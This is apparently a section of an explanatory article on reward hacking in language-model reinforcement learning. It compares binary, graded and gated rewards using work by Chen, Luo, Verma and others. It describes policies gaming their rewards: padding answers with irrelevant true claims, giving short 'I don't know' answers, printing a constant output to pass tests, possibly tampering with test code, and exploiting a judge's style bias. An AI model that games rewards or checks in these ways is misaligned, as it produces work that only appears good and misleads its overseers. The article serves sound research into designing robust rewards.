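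Chen and colleagues found that a policy can exploit VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant facts or by replacing details with vague statements that are obviously true. Suppose a response makes eight true claims and two false ones, for a score of 0.8. Adding ten irrelevant true claims raises the score to 18/20, or 0.9, without correcting anything. The binary reward stays at 0 until both false claims are gone.

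But the binary reward can be hacked too, because responses with fewer claims are more likely to be entirely true. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a response with ten claims is entirely true only 35% of the time, while a response with one claim is true 90% of the time. The expected VeriScore is 0.9 for both. In one set of experiments with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative responses. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

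Shorter responses aren't always worse, though. After binary training, the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. The model also learned to answer short questions with "I don't know", which earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing. When it had to give an answer, it was as accurate as before.

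Two further experiments help separate the effect of the number of grades from the effect of what they measure. In one, the language model that had given the binary verdicts instead rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The policy learned to exploit the judge's bias toward certain styles, so adding grades did make this judge easier to hack.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues made VeriScore binary by giving a reward of 1 if the score reached 0.5. This still made the model worse at chat. A threshold doesn't stop padding, since a response with four true claims and six false ones can pass if the model adds two irrelevant true ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that their reward works because it is binary *and* judges the response as a whole.

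### All-or-nothing tests for programs

An obvious graded reward for programming is the share of tests a program passes, but some developers avoid it. In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B, a programming model trained on 24,000 problems. They found that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets often produced no reward or a misleading one, which destabilised training. According to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*, each problem they used had at least five tests, and the model earned a reward only if its program passed all of them. For problems with many tests, they used the 15 hardest.

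Another news article, *Open-source AI matches coding abilities of proprietary models*, says this rule is meant to avoid problems seen with partial rewards. Such problems could arise if, for example, a puzzle has ten tests and the right output is "NO" in six of them. A program that always prints "NO" would earn 0.6 with a partial reward but 0 with an all-or-nothing reward.

Requiring a program to pass every test also makes extra tests more valuable. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. On average it passes half the tests, however many there are, but its chance of passing all of them falls from 3% with five tests to 0.003% with 15. The actual benefit is smaller because real test results aren't independent, and a program with one bug may pass or fail many tests together. The all-or-nothing rule also doesn't stop a program that passes every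 test by tampering with the test code.

DeepCoder shows that all-or-nothing rewards can work. It scored 60.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* also describes a reward based on test outcomes. But the success of these models doesn't show how much hacking partial credit would have caused. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried dense rewards in a coding environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, but the results were unclear.

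### Word overlap and box overlap

Two graded rewards can differ greatly in how easy they are to hack. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that learned to score well without answering well, and contrasts it with an image model whose score measured something very close to its goal.

The agent was a 4-billion-parameter language model that answered questions by searching a collection of text. The main part of its reward was F1, which measures the overlap between the words in its answer and those in the reference answer. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer,

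$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "Michelle Obama" gets an F1 of 0.5 despite naming the wrong person. "President Barack Obama" gets 0.8, although it fails an exact-match test.

Verma added a bonus for basing answers on the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and about 88% of answers appeared to be grounded in the text. But the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302, training collapsed as responses became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

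Verma blames the fall in accuracy on the five-part sum, in which good search behaviour earns points even if the answer is wrong. Elsewhere, Verma describes the same fall as a failure of F1, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed. Some of the fall may also reflect correct answers with extra words, which exact match doesn't count as correct.

With the extra terms removed and only F1 left, the agent searched excessively, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600 because it was collapsing. Training lasted longer with the five-part sum, but accuracy still declined. More components therefore don't always make a reward easier to hack, because some can close loopholes that others leave open.

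The image model had to draw a box around an object described in words, such as a red cup on the left. Its reward was the area where its box and the correct box overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. For two squares 100 pixels wide, this reward is 0.82 if one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, 0.33 if it is 50 pixels to the right, and 0 if they don't overlap. The average reward rose from 0.321 to 0.881 in 44 steps but had fallen to 0.790 by the end of training, after 84 steps.

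Box overlap is as finely graded as word overlap, but the model can't raise it without locating the object more accurately. The scoring code still has to handle invalid boxes. If a model places the right edge to the left of the left edge, the box has a negative width, which can produce a meaningless score. Verma's code treats the area of such a box as zero.

The contrast makes sense, but the experiments are small. Verma trained on one or a few GPUs, usually with too few random seeds to establish small differences. Verma estimates that reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each method if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. Evaluation was also unreliable. Two tests of one later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall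 attributed to reward hacking.

### Rewarding style only when the answer is correct

Suppose a reward is correctness plus 0.5 times a style score. A policy answers 5% of questions correctly, and its style score averages 0.2 for both correct and wrong answers. Raising the average style score to 0.8 increases its average reward by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, while doubling its accuracy to 10% increases it by only 0.05. The style improvement therefore adds six times as much reward, and is probably easier to learn.

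Gating removes this incentive by counting style only for correct answers. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $s$ is the style score, the average reward changes from $c + 0.5s$ to $c + 0.5cs$.

| Improvement | Gain without gating | Gain with gating |
|---|---|---|
| Style rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Correctness rises from 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.055 |

With gating, improving correctness at first adds more than three times as much reward as improving style. This changes as the policy improves. At 50% accuracy, the same improvement in style adds 0.15, while another 5 points of accuracy still add only 0.055, because half of the answers are now correct and better style earns reward on all of them.

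At 5% accuracy, about 66% of GRPO groups of eight contain no correct answer. Without gating, style alone determines the update for these groups. Gating blocks this hack by giving every answer in these groups a reward of 0, but it also brings back the problem of uniform groups, which produce no update.

Yang's five-part reward does nearly the reverse of gating, because it encourages good presentation mainly in wrong answers. Wrong answers keep their full bonuses for formatting, units and fractions. A correct answer already earns the maximum of 1, so clipping stops these bonuses from raising its score unless they offset the penalty for violating a conservation law.

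Verma used a softer gate for the search agent. If $A$ is the total of the bonuses and penalties, the reward is

$$R = F_1 + \frac{F_1}{1+e^{-F_1}}\,A.$$

The factor in front of $A$ is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped and that a version without the gate did worse. Verma justifies a gradual gate partly on the grounds that it keeps the reward differentiable, but the policy gradient doesn't require a differentiable reward. A more convincing reason is that an almost correct answer still earns some credit for good search behaviour.

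The gate can reward wrong answers because it relies on F1, which gives credit for partial matches. "Michelle Obama" has an F1 of 0.5 when the correct answer is "Barack Obama", so it still earns 31% of the bonuses. The gate also removes penalties from completely wrong answers, so an agent with an F1 of 0 can search 20 times without losing any reward. For tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends applying the rules on format, safety and repeated actions whether or not the agent succeeds, and making only extras such as efficiency depend on success or confirmed progress.

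A policy that almost never succeeds learns little from a gated reward. Verma suggests doing supervised fine-tuning first, giving partial credit for correctness, or starting with easier tasks. The partial credit should measure progress towards the answer, because credit for presentation would bring back the original incentive.

### Grades, speed and the gap between proxy and goal

Reward hacking can come from finer grades, faster optimisation or a proxy that differs from the goal. These causes are easy to confuse because each can raise the score while quality falls.

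Hacking requires a difference between the proxy and the goal, but it doesn't require a smooth reward. If the proxy and the goal are identical, raising one raises the other, however many grades the reward has. The policy may still stall on mediocre outputs, but that is slow learning, not hacking. A reward with only two grades can be very easy to hack, as Moya and colleagues' verifier was when it checked only the last two digits.

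A graded reward can let a model exploit a small bias in the judge that a pass-or-fail reward would mostly remove. Suppose a judge scores outputs 0.05 too high whenever they sound confident. A graded reward includes the extra 0.05 every time. If most outputs deserve a score near 0 or 1, a pass mark of 0.5 removes almost all of this benefit, because the extra 0.05 rarely changes whether an output passes.

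But if true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pass mark gives no such protection. Sounding confident then moves 5% of outputs from fail to pass, and each gains a full point, so the average gain is still 0.05. Turning a graded score into a pass-or-fail one therefore helps most when few outputs are near the pass mark. It helps little if the policy can easily push outputs past that mark, for example by padding a response to raise its VeriScore.

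A policy that is optimised faster reaches the harmful region sooner. Razin and colleagues found that true quality levelled off earlier when policies were trained on high-variance proxy rewards than when they were trained on the ground-truth reward. Finer grades can speed up learning, but not if the scores are too close together, as they were for the geometric diagrams.

Comparing two rewards after the same number of steps can therefore make the faster one look easier to hack. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' curve, the gain in true quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4. Suppose two rewards follow exactly this curve, but after 60 steps one policy has reached a divergence of 4 and the other has reached 36. The slower policy has gained 1.31 and the faster one only 0.62, even though the faster one would also have gained 1.31 if stopped at a divergence of 4. Yang compared the binary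 and five-part rewards at the same step, so differences in speed could account for some of the gap in accuracy. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, with several seeds for each reward, would show how much of the gap remains.
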